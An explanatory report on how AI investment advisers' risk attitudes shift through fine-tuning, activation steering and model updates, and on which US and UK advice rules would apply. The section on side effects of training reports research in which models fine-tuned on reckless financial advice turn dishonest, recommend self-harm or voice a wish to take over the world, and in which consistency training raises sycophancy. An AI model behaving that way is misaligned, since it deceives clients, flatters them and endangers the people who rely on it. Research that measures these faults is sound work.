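# How Financial Suitability Regulation Would Treat AI Advisers Whose Risk Attitude Shifts

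## Risk attitude, optimism and the basic duties of an investment adviser

An investment adviser recommends investments to a client or manages the client's money directly, usually for a fee. In most countries, the law requires advisers to learn about a client first and then recommend only what suits that client. A robo-adviser is software that does part of this work. It gives the client a questionnaire about age, income, aims and likely reaction to a loss, then matches the answers to a portfolio, traditionally by fixed, written rules that people can read. An AI adviser recommends investments or manages a portfolio using a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of text. It has no such rules to read, and its recommendations depend on billions of numerical weights, the firm's instructions and whatever the client types.

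An AI adviser's recommendations can change without anyone editing a rule. A firm might train the model further to make it sound friendlier, or the model's supplier might replace it with a newer version. A client who would have been advised in March to hold about half their portfolio in stocks may then be advised in June to hold about three quarters. The shift is unannounced if clients do not know about it, and often the firm does not know either. The client sees the same portfolio whether the adviser's risk attitude has changed, so that it recommends taking more uncertainty for the same expected gain, or its optimism has changed, so that it bases its recommendations on higher expected returns.

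### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of $50. A person's certainty equivalent for the toss is the sure sum they would find exactly as attractive as the toss. Someone with a certainty equivalent of $40 is risk-averse and would give up $10 of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. Someone with a certainty equivalent of $50 is risk-neutral, and someone with one of $60 is risk-seeking.

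The same choices can also measure a language model's risk attitude. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, offered a model an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The gamble pays $3,200 on average, so a model that picks the sure sum gives up $200 in expected value. For a machine adviser, risk attitude means only how much expected return its choices give up to avoid uncertainty, whether or not the software feels anything.

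Economists usually summarize the pattern with one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Suppose a coin toss will turn savings of $50,000 into either $60,000 or $40,000. To someone with a coefficient of 0, the toss is worth its average, $50,000. With a coefficient of 2, it is worth the same as a guaranteed $48,000, and with a coefficient of 3, about $47,070. (The usual formula values an outcome of c dollars at c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the coefficient. At γ = 2 that is −1/c, and the $48,000 follows from averaging −1/60,000 and −1/40,000.) Lowering the coefficient from 3 to 2 changes the value of this $50,000 gamble by only about $930, but it has a much larger effect on a portfolio.

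### The Merton formula

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, worked out how much of a person's savings should go into stocks when the alternative is a safe asset with a known return. If the investor's coefficient of relative risk aversion is constant and stocks follow a random walk, the best share in stocks is also constant, regardless of how rich the investor is or how many years remain.

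Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a set of notes by economists at Johns Hopkins University, gets to nearly the same place by a shorter road. The investor picks the share s that maximises

s × (expected excess return) − ½ × (risk aversion) × s² × (variance)

where the excess return is what stocks earn above the safe asset and the variance is the square of their volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The gain grows in proportion to s while the penalty for risk grows with its square, so at some point another dollar in stocks costs more in risk than it adds in return. Setting the derivative to zero finds that point:

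share in stocks = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance)

Elm Wealth's *What Our Market Return Forecasts Really Mean* (2017), a wealth manager's commentary on the rule, works it with an expected return of 4%, volatility of 16% and risk aversion of 3. The variance is 0.16² = 0.0256, and 0.04 / (3 × 0.0256) comes to 52%. Changing the inputs while holding volatility at 16% gives the following:

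| Expected excess return | Risk aversion | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 | 52% |
| 5% | 3 | 65% |
| 6% | 3 | 78% |
| 4% | 2 | 78% |
| 6% | 4.5 | 52% |

An adviser that moves from 52% to 78% may have lost a third of its risk aversion, or it may have raised its forecast for stocks by half. The allocation alone cannot show which. In the last row, the adviser has become both much more optimistic and much more cautious, and its recommendation has not changed. Anyone who watches only allocations would miss both changes until a shift in the market or in the wording of a question affected one but not the other.

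Distinguishing optimism from risk attitude matters because the two faults need different corrections. Optimism is a belief about markets, which a firm can compare with its own forecasts and correct. But the client decides how willing they are to bear losses, and an adviser that substitutes its own willingness is at fault even if its forecasts are perfect. The two can also be tested separately. A choice between gambles with stated odds reflects risk attitude because there is nothing to forecast, while a simple request for a return forecast measures optimism.

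Changes in the volatility estimate or in the meaning of "expected return" can have the same effect on a portfolio as a shift in risk aversion or in the return forecast. An adviser that estimates stock volatility at 13% a year instead of 16% also arrives at roughly 78% in stocks, with its return forecast and risk aversion unchanged. Merton's formula needs the simple average of yearly returns, which exceeds the compound rate by about half the variance, or 1.3 percentage points at 16% volatility. Elm Wealth surveyed 118 finance professionals and found that 83% understood their own long-run forecast as the middle outcome, which corresponds to the compound rate. Converting a 4% compound forecast to a simple average gives 5.3%, which raises the stock share from 52% to 69%. A model that starts reading "4% a year" as a compound rate instead of a simple average would therefore add 17 percentage points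 of stocks to a portfolio with no change in its risk aversion or outlook.

The formula is used here to identify the combinations of belief and risk appetite that would produce a given recommendation, though an AI adviser need not compute anything like it. It should not be used to decide what any real person ought to hold. Econ-ARK points out that it assumes an investor with no wages and no risks except the investment itself, and that the problem has no such simple solution once labour income is uncertain.

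### The client's tolerance and capacity

The client has a risk attitude too, which advisers split into parts. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* (2017), by the risk-profiling specialist Greg Davies, separates a client's willingness to take risk from the ability to take it. It uses "risk tolerance" only for the stable, reasoned willingness to take risk over the long term, not for the nervousness and enthusiasm that show up in a client's trading. Risk capacity is the financial ability to take risk. It depends on how much the client owns outside the portfolio and would be willing to sell, how secure the client's future income is, what bills are coming and whether any of them can wait.

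According to Davies, the right level of risk for most people is the lower of their willingness and their capacity to take it. He thinks capacity is the lower one for most investors, and that the industry neglects it because it is harder to measure. In 2011 guidance that is now on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) website, British supervisors reported that most advisers considered a customer's attitude to risk but many failed to take proper account of capacity for loss.

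Sources disagree about whether a risk profile should include a third ingredient, the return a client needs. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, includes this "risk need". In its example, a client who can save $75,000 a year and wants $3.5 million in 20 years needs a return of about 8.18% a year, and the adviser should start from that figure. Davies would exclude risk need in nearly all cases, because taking more risk to reach an expensive goal also raises the chance of missing every goal. His position looks safer for an AI adviser, since many clients will tell it what return they require.

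The examples that follow all use one client, who is 58, has moderate risk tolerance and has $50,000 invested. The firm's policy allows such clients to hold between 45% and 70% in stocks, which here means $22,500 to $35,000. The firm chose this range itself. CFA Institute observed in 2020 that no recognised regulator had specified how to translate the results of a risk profile into a portfolio, which leaves firms to set their own ranges and defend them.

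At 52%, the client holds about $26,000 in stocks, and a 40% fall in the market would cost about $10,400 if everything else held its value. At 78%, the same fall would cost about $15,600, but a simple check against policy would stop that recommendation because it lies outside the band. If the adviser's expected excess return instead drifts from 4% to 5% while its risk aversion stays at 3, the recommendation becomes 65%. The client would lose about $13,000 in the same fall, but the recommendation would pass the check because it is inside the band. A good deal of drift can therefore go unnoticed within a band wide enough to leave room for judgement. With risk aversion at 3, the adviser's forecast could move anywhere between about 3.5% and 5.4% without taking this client's allocation outside the band.

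### How the adviser's own attitude gets into the advice

In principle, an adviser's recommendations should depend on the adviser's forecast and the client's risk tolerance, not on the adviser's own appetite for risk. In practice, human advisers' own appetite for risk does affect what they recommend.

Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, tested it with a 2015 survey in Germany. They measured the risk tolerance and return expectations of 424 independent advisers and 450 lay people, then asked each to divide the savings of five fictional clients between risky and safe assets, with no commission at stake. Even after accounting for the clients' characteristics, they found that participants with higher risk tolerance recommended more risky assets, as did those who expected higher returns over ten years. Risk appetite and optimism,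 the two factors in the formula, were each separately associated with the advice. Because the clients were fictional, the result may not fully generalize to real advice.

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in real accounts, using records from four Canadian financial institutions that covered more than 10,000 advisers and some 800,000 clients. The available client characteristics, including age, income and stated risk tolerance, together explained only 13% of the variation in how much clients held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32%. Evidence from clients who switched advisers suggests that this was not simply because bold clients choose bold advisers. In that group, adding the adviser's identity raised the explained share from 30% to 45%, even after controlling for every lasting difference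 between clients. Where the data included an adviser's own portfolio, that portfolio predicted the clients' risk-taking better than any other available information.

Advisers can give bad advice because they believe it is good. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to, in expensive and poorly diversified funds. A search for conflicts of interest would therefore miss a fair amount of bad advice, including bad advice from an AI adviser that earns no commission and has merely become more optimistic about stocks.

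Language models differ in their default risk attitudes. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a broker's standard client questionnaire 100 times each. On risk tolerance, where a higher score means a more aggressive investor, GPT-4o averaged 24.7, Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.0 and Llama 3.1 19.7. All three models are now old, and a questionnaire about oneself does not directly test how a model advises someone else. Still, a firm that changes its model supplier may also change its adviser's risk attitude. That change could affect every client the firm has if one model serves them all, whereas a human adviser's quirks affect only that adviser's own clients.

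### Fine-tuning and steering

Developers can also alter an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand conversations in the firm's preferred style. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the changes last until someone trains the model again or restores the old copy. They can affect behaviour the developers did not intend to change.

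Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its internal activations, as it processes text, and steering adds a chosen set of numbers to those activations while the model runs. When the addition is removed, the original behaviour returns. Zhu and colleagues use the word more broadly for any targeted intervention on a model, including instructions and retraining, but they used this method to push a model's choices between gambles towards or away from risk. An adviser steered this way can therefore have exactly the same weights on file as the version the firm approved.

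### Fit, disclosure and model controls

Three kinds of rule apply to a change like this. Rules on fit concern whether a recommendation is right for the client. Many countries call this requirement suitability. In the United States, investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, while Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers. Rules on fit call for much the same information any careful adviser would want. The FCA's *Assessing suitability* lists the client's finances, objectives, attitude to risk, capacity for loss, and knowledge and experience of investments. Disclosure rules concern whether the client knows enough about the adviser and how it produces advice. Model controls concern whether the firm tested the model, understood its limits, approved it for this use and would notice if it changed. When the 58-year-old's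 recommendation goes from 52% to 65%, the new portfolio may still fit, even while the client relies on a description of the old adviser and the firm's test report covers a model it no longer runs.

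## How training, editing and updates change an AI adviser's risk attitude

People can deliberately change an AI adviser's risk attitude by fine-tuning or steering the model, and other changes may also shift it as a side effect. The best-measured cases are deliberate changes to small open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. These cases show how far the attitude can move and how little work that takes, but they provide much less evidence about how often it moves by accident.

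### Training towards a chosen risk attitude

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, to adopt two risk attitudes they had specified in advance. They gave the model the expected return and volatility of two portfolios, and it had to answer with the letter A or B.

A language model picks each word by scoring every word that could come next, and the gap between the scores for A and B sets the odds of each answer. With an open model, researchers can read the scores directly, so they learn how strongly the model leans towards a portfolio as well as which one it picks. Buchanan and Foster assumed that the scores follow a simple formula:

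value of a portfolio = expected return − β × (volatility² + expected return²)

Returns and volatility are in percentage points, and β is the model's risk aversion. At the volatility in the Merton example, β is roughly the coefficient of relative risk aversion divided by 200, so a coefficient of 3 corresponds to a β of about 0.015. Suppose a safer portfolio has an expected return of 6% and volatility of 10%, and a riskier one has 10% and 35%. The riskier portfolio returns 4 points more, but its squared return and squared volatility add up to 1,325, against 136 for the safer one. It scores higher only if β is below 4/1,189, or about 0.0034.

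Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards a β of 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk altogether, and a second towards 0.0045. For every pair of portfolios in the training set, they calculated the score gap that the target β implied, then adjusted the weights to bring the model's actual gap closer to it. On pairs outside the training set, they measured β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the targets fall outside, at about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the measured values. The misses hardly matter in practice, and the second model's risk aversion was off by little more than 1%.

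Training also made the model more decisive. Before training, its β was about 0.009, higher than either target, but its answers barely responded to differences in value. By the fitted formula, it would have picked the riskier portfolio in the example about 43% of the time. Training to the 0.0045 target halved its measured risk aversion but also made it about 18 times as sensitive to differences in value, so it would pick that portfolio about 26% of the time. A firm that only counted risky choices on this pair would wrongly conclude that training had made the model more cautious.

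In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used a utility function to choose between pairs of gambles with stated odds, then trained six open models of 7 or 8 billion weights on those choices. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the chosen answer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation usually worked better. Neither method needed a target score for each answer.

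After training with direct preference optimisation, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B matched 92.2% of new choices when the target was a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, and 98.3% when the target was −5, which is strongly risk-seeking. The target choices include some randomness, so even a perfect copy would have matched 94.3% and 99.9% respectively. Training the model to be reckless was therefore at least as easy as training it to be cautious. Putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt, without training, did not improve the match.

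The new attitudes carried over imperfectly to other questions. When Wang and colleagues offered four gambles instead of two, the Llama model's accuracy for the coefficient of 1 fell to 77.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a standard psychological questionnaire about risky behaviour, training changed answers about money more than those about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

The model trained to seek risk also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other versions did. The training gambles came with stated odds, yet training on them seems to have changed both how much risk the model would accept and how it judged risk. An adviser with this fault could record a client's tolerance correctly and still recommend too much of a fund because it underestimates the fund's risk.

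A firm might do this kind of training for a good reason, to make advice fit the client. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried it with 400 invented people. Before any training, they asked Llama 3 8B to act as each person and divide $10 between an S&P 500 fund and Treasury notes. On average, the model put $6.51 into the stock fund for people aged 20 to 30 and $4.31 for people aged 50 to 60. In a harder task, which inferred attitudes to gains and losses from a series of gambles, its answers were nearly the same for everyone.

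Liu and colleagues then trained their models to favour statements that matched each person's attitude, such as a line about the thrill of risky bets for someone who likes risk. They report that the models' choices fitted the people better afterwards, particularly in the complex tasks. But the attitudes used for training were a model's guesses, and in the researchers' test Llama had classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Surveys do find a difference in that direction, but an adviser trained on such labels would learn to assume that a client is cautious because she is a woman, instead of relying on her answers.

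### What ordinary instruction training does

A newly built language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They do this to make the model useful, and any effect on its risk attitude is incidental.

Wang and colleagues compared two models before and after this step. They used a 13-question risk tolerance questionnaire from financial planning, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risk, and averaged the scores from 20 runs. They repeated the test with prompts that set an aggressive or a cautious tone.

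| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 |

With a neutral prompt, both models became a little more cautious, though all four scores were in the questionnaire's "average" band. The models' sensitivity to the prompt's tone changed more. The gap between scores with aggressive and cautious prompts grew from 9.8 to 27.5 points for Llama and from 20.2 to 28.7 points for Qwen.

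Someone who tested only the neutral prompt would have reported a drop of two to four points and missed most of the change. In an adviser, a change like this could leave the typical recommendation the same but widen the gap between the advice given to clients who sound bold and those who sound nervous. Some of that responsiveness is desirable, since advice should reflect a client's attitude to risk. But a model that reacts more to tone may only be reacting to the client's mood, which Davies would not count as risk tolerance.

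### Steering and rewritten instructions

Researchers can steer a model towards risk by adding certain numbers to its activations. Zhu and colleagues found which numbers to add by matching the model's choices to its internal activity. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, a run of 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying odds. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. Gambles the model favoured stayed longer, so the run gradually built up a record of its preferences.

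Zhu and colleagues then recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was. They used a regression to find which activations rose and fell with its preferences, and took the regression coefficients as the steering numbers. They also tried a cruder method, taking the difference between the model's activations for words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", but this had far less effect on the model's choices.

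Steering with the regression's numbers changed how the model gambled, how it rated 150 real-life risks such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, and how it wrote. When steered towards risk, it more often completed sentences with mild phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", and when steered away from risk, it used sterner ones such as "never right". If the same happened in an adviser, clients could receive a riskier recommendation with a milder description of the risk, and many of them would rely on that description to spot the problem.

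Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used a more selective tool, a sparse autoencoder, on the same model. This is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Chen and colleagues picked one associated with avoidance and caution and turned it up in small steps while asking the model to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US Treasuries. The probability that the model chose Treasuries rose smoothly.

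By contrast, when Chen and colleagues gave the model written instructions to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, its choices moved in sudden jumps. They found jumps with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 too, so Gemma's small size does not explain them. The instructions also changed concepts they did not mention, and the largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in risk aversion.

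The disturbance could worsen decisions that don't depend on risk. In one test, the model chose between two projects with the same risk, one with a net present value of $12 million and the other $7 million. No degree of risk aversion justifies choosing the $7 million project. The model chose correctly at every strength of feature adjustment that Chen and colleagues tried, but it eventually switched to the worse project as they strengthened the written instruction.

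Instructions are the easiest part of an AI adviser for a firm to change. Steering a model's activations is open mainly to the supplier, or to a firm that runs an open model itself, because suppliers of commercial models generally give firms no access to the activations. But anyone with access to the adviser's prompt can add a line asking for a bit more caution with older clients. On this evidence, that line could have no effect, make the adviser more cautious than intended, or worsen some other judgement.

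In a separate experiment on optimism, Chen and colleagues adjusted a feature for positive sentiment. The model classed about 2.1 million Reuters alerts on US companies from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad for the share price. It classed 67.6% as good without adjustment, 58.4% with the feature turned down and 77.4% with it turned up. When told in words to be less optimistic, it classed 0.2% or less as good, which made the classifications almost useless.

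The model's ordinary level of optimism was probably too high, because turning the feature down raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of a simulated trading strategy from 4.24 to 4.51. But a client's allocation depends on a forecast of the long-run return on stocks, which is quite different from a one-day reaction to company news. Chen and colleagues also adjusted caution in one task and sentiment in another, so their results don't show whether a model made more cautious would also forecast lower returns.

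### Side effects of training on risky financial advice

A firm that fine-tunes a model on its past conversations with clients might include advice that was too aggressive for the clients who received it. Researchers have studied an extreme version of this mistake by training models on only bad advice. The models can then behave badly on subjects far outside their training, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to recommend reckless investments may also recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world.

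Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on risky financial advice. They then asked it 168 questions from outside finance, eight times each, and had another model judge the answers. Of the 1,344 answers, 464 (34.5%) were coherent but misaligned. The rate was 26.8% for a version trained on harmful medical advice and 27.3% for one trained on dangerous sports advice.

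A small part of the model accounted for much of the effect. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of five attention heads, which pass information between words, with the original model's output. On a smaller set of nine questions, this lowered the finance model's rate from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

Larger models can also become misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Its score also fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. The drop in honesty may be the more troubling result for an adviser, since clients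 rely on the adviser for an honest account of what they are buying.

Herbster and colleagues then steered the damaged model towards honesty. Their best method raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above where it had started, but 24.2% of answers to the other questions were still misaligned. A firm that repaired and retested only the fault it had measured would have concluded that the model was better than before the damage.

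The effect is much weaker when the bad advice is only part of the training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made six models by training two open models on risky financial, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each training set. Only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial data showed notable misalignment on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). Gemma-2-9B trained on the same data showed almost none. The rates from these experiments are not strictly comparable because the questions differed, but the drop is large.

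A real firm's training data would probably look more like the mixed set, so spillover is less of a concern. But including ordinary chat gives no reason to think the model's financial advice became sound. A model that is reckless only about money would do well on a general safety test, so mixing in other data may make the fault that matters most in an adviser harder to notice.

These experiments count harmful answers but do not report how far the models' risk aversion or return forecasts shifted, so nobody could use them to predict a change in a client's stock allocation.

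Later training can also remove one fault while strengthening another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings, using its own output instead of human labels. Related techniques are commonly used to train commercial and open models. They applied the methods to 108 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, that they had deliberately made faulty. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. All seven increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, more often than they reduced it.

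Africa and Mani's sycophancy test used arithmetic, so it is only weak evidence of how a model would respond to a client who insists that technology stocks cannot fall. One of their training examples is more relevant. A user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. In a second version, the user adds that they are willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and the method trains the model to answer as if they had not said so. That is probably right for an emergency fund, because the client has little capacity for loss. Applied generally, though, this training would teach an adviser to disregard what clients say about their risk tolerance, which is not among the four faults that Africa and Mani measured.

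### Updates from the model's supplier

When a supplier replaces a commercial model, an advisory firm often cannot tell how the new version was trained. The experiments described so far offer only indirect evidence of how such an update might affect risk attitude. Researchers who changed a model's risk attitude did so deliberately, in open models of no more than 9 billion weights. Unintended effects appeared in models of up to 70 billion weights, but only after researchers had trained them on harmful or otherwise flawed examples. Wang and colleagues came closest to observing an accidental shift in risk attitude when they measured the effect of instruction tuning in two small models. None of these experiments followed a commercial adviser with real clients through an update.

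Comparing related models gives some idea of what an update could do. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained to reason at length before answering. It scored 24.92 on the neutral questionnaire, less than a point from the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but its choices between gambles were far harder to predict. The best-fitting utility function correctly predicted 94% of the instruction-tuned model's choices and only 60% of the reasoning model's, when random guessing would get about half right. If a supplier replaced the first model with the second, the average risk score would hardly change, but the advice might become much less consistent from one question to the next.

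Buchanan and Foster measured default risk aversion in twelve models, including five commercial ones. All were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Between the 6% and 10% portfolios, the least risk-averse model would lean towards the riskier one and the most risk-averse towards the safer one.

Models from the same company differed too. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights had a β of about 0.008, compared with about 0.004 for the newer Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a β of 0.007, compared with 0.004 for the cheaper GPT-4o mini. A firm could make either switch to improve quality or cut costs, without considering risk. In the Merton formula, halving risk aversion doubles the share in stocks, which would move the 58-year-old client from 52% in stocks to a portfolio entirely in stocks.

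A real switch might well have a smaller effect. The models differ in size as well as age, and Buchanan and Foster asked for a single letter, with no reasoning and no particular client. Their figures describe what a model does when its instructions don't specify how much risk to take. An adviser that reads a client's questionnaire, reasons through it and has to stay within a policy band is less free to follow its default. A firm would have to test its own system to find out how much less.

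The evidence on optimism is weaker. Chen and colleagues associate the over-optimism of language models with the training that makes them agreeable assistants, citing a 2024 study of ChatGPT's forecasts by Nicole Liu and Sam Kirshner. A supplier could plausibly raise an adviser's return forecasts this way while trying only to make it more pleasant. But Chen and colleagues adjusted the optimism of an already trained model and did not compare its forecasts before and after that training, so their experiment cannot show how much the training contributed.

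Some updates happen without any decision by the firm. Buchanan and Foster requested four of the five commercial models by a dated or numbered version, but the name they used for Google's Gemini model ended in "latest". Such a name normally points to whatever version the supplier is currently running. If a firm uses one, its AI adviser's risk attitude can therefore change even though the firm's own staff changed nothing. To avoid this, the firm has to request a fixed version, and the supplier has to keep that version available.

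## Deciding which rules apply to an AI adviser

An app that tells the 58-year-old client to hold 65% in stocks might belong to an advisory firm, a broker, a bank or the maker of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Even if the same language model wrote the recommendation in all four cases, the rules would differ, because financial law applies to the people and companies that give advice, not the models they use. A firm or an examiner therefore has to determine which company is legally advising the client before asking whether any rule covers a shift in the model's risk attitude.

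### The US definition of an investment adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, such as stocks, bonds and fund shares. In a 1987 release, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read each part of that definition broadly.

Advice can be about securities without naming one. In the staff's view, general advice on whether to hold securities instead of other assets is enough, so "65% in stocks" qualifies. Compensation means any economic benefit. The adviser need not charge separately for the advice, and someone other than the client can pay.

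Advising does not have to be the company's main business either. The staff would treat a company as being in the business of advising if it presents itself as an adviser, charges for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare occasions. Specific advice includes telling a client what percentage to put into a particular type of fund. The release is only the staff's view, and a court could read the Act more narrowly.

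The Act excludes several groups that would otherwise meet the definition, including banks, some brokers and the publishers of general financial publications. These exclusions account for most of the differences between the four arrangements.

### An advisory firm running its own model

An advisory firm that charges clients for an AI adviser's recommendations clearly meets the definition of an investment adviser. Larger firms register with the SEC and most smaller ones with a state, but a firm that advises only through an interactive website can register with the SEC regardless of size. The SEC tightened its rule for these internet advisers in 2024. The rule describes their service as advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies, which fits AI advisers as well as robo-advisers.

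The firm owes its client a fiduciary duty whether an employee, a set of fixed rules or a language model produces the advice. If a supplier's update to the model raises the client's recommended stock allocation from 52% to 65%, the firm has given that new advice, even if nobody there knew about the update.

The model's supplier is probably not an adviser, since it sells a general tool to a firm that decides how to use it. But the limits of the definition are uncertain. In 2022, the SEC asked for public comment on whether companies that supply indexes and model portfolios might be investment advisers. A company selling a model trained to pick portfolios would be more likely to count as an adviser than one selling a general-purpose model.

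Reg BI applies to the firm only if it is also a broker, and bank supervisors' guidance on models does not apply. The SEC requires written compliance policies but has no rule specifically about validating models.

### A broker whose tool makes recommendations

A broker carries out trades for customers and often suggests some of them. The Advisers Act excludes a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to that business and that receives no special compensation for the advice. A broker that earns commissions on trades can offer an AI tool that suggests funds and stay within the exclusion. It would probably lose the exclusion if it charged a yearly percentage of the account for the tool's advice. It would also lose the exclusion if it let the tool trade freely without asking the customer, because the SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over an account is not incidental.

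A broker within the exclusion must follow Reg BI, but only when making a recommendation to a retail customer. A message is more likely to count as a recommendation if a customer would reasonably take it as a call to act, or if it is closely tailored to that customer. The SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, enforce Reg BI.

In 2001, FINRA's predecessor explained when software makes a recommendation. A search tool that lists the funds matching a customer's own criteria does not make one, but a program that suggests particular securities based on the customer's past trades does. An AI tool can list funds and suggest securities in the same conversation. After an update, it might move more readily from listing funds to suggesting one, and the broker would then be making recommendations it had not planned to make.

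An adviser with a continuing relationship with a client generally has to keep checking that its advice still fits, but Reg BI does not require a broker to monitor an account after a trade unless the broker has agreed to. If a broker's AI tool recommended too much risk in March and an update corrected it in June, a customer who bought in March might never be told.

### A bank's wealth arm

Many banks run their wealth business through separate companies that register as advisers or brokers and follow the rules already described. If the bank itself gives the advice, for instance through its trust department, the client is not dealing with an SEC-registered adviser, because the Advisers Act excludes banks. Reg BI generally does not apply either.

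Bank supervisors have their own rules for investment advice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, treats a bank that charges for this advice as a fiduciary. At least once every calendar year, the bank must review the assets in each account where it has discretion over investments. State trust law usually adds a duty to invest prudently.

A yearly review could catch a portfolio that no longer fits the client, but it is less likely to catch a change in the model if the new allocation stays within the firm's policy band. Banks, unlike advisers and brokers, have supervisory guidance on model risk, although its usefulness here depends on whether it covers language models.

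### A general chatbot answering a money question

Suppose the client pays $20 a month for a general chatbot, describes their savings and asks what to do with them. The chatbot recommends putting 65% into a named index fund. This is advice about a security, and the subscription is an economic benefit to the company even though it also pays for help with recipes and essays. A chatbot with millions of users will probably give answers like this every day. Under the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation, there is a serious argument that the company is an investment adviser.

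The company could reply that it sells a general writing tool, never presents itself as an adviser and cannot control what people ask. It would also cite terms of service saying that the chatbot does not give financial advice. This disclaimer would have limited effect, because the definition depends on what a company does. The general-tool argument is better, especially for a free service, where any compensation is harder to connect to the advice.

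The company might also rely on the exclusion for publishers, which covers genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser and then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion because they offered impersonal commentary rather than advice tailored to any subscriber's portfolio.

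A chatbot's explanation of how index funds work resembles Lowe's newsletters, but an answer based on one client's age, savings and fear of losses does not, because it is written for that client alone. In 2000, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss an SEC case against Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold stock picks online as "Tokyo Joe". The SEC alleged that Park had also advised subscribers individually by email and in a chat room, which made it much harder for him to claim the publisher exclusion.

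Three justices in *Lowe v. SEC* thought that Lowe was an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters. A chatbot company would probably make a similar argument, though that argument is weakest for personal advice to a paying client.

If the company is not an adviser, the client has no right to advice that suits them. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can still act against deceptive business practices, such as a false claim that the chatbot's advice is impartial. But a company has not necessarily deceived anyone when its model starts rating stocks more favorably, so these laws would be a poor way to catch an unannounced shift.

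### Advice and guidance in the United Kingdom

In the UK, it matters less whether an adviser, a broker or a bank's wealth arm runs the model, because the FCA supervises how all of them treat their clients. It is harder to distinguish regulated advice, which requires FCA authorisation, from guidance, which generally does not. For most firms that already have authorisation, advice is regulated when it is a personal recommendation. This means that the firm recommends a step such as buying or selling a particular investment, and either presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances.

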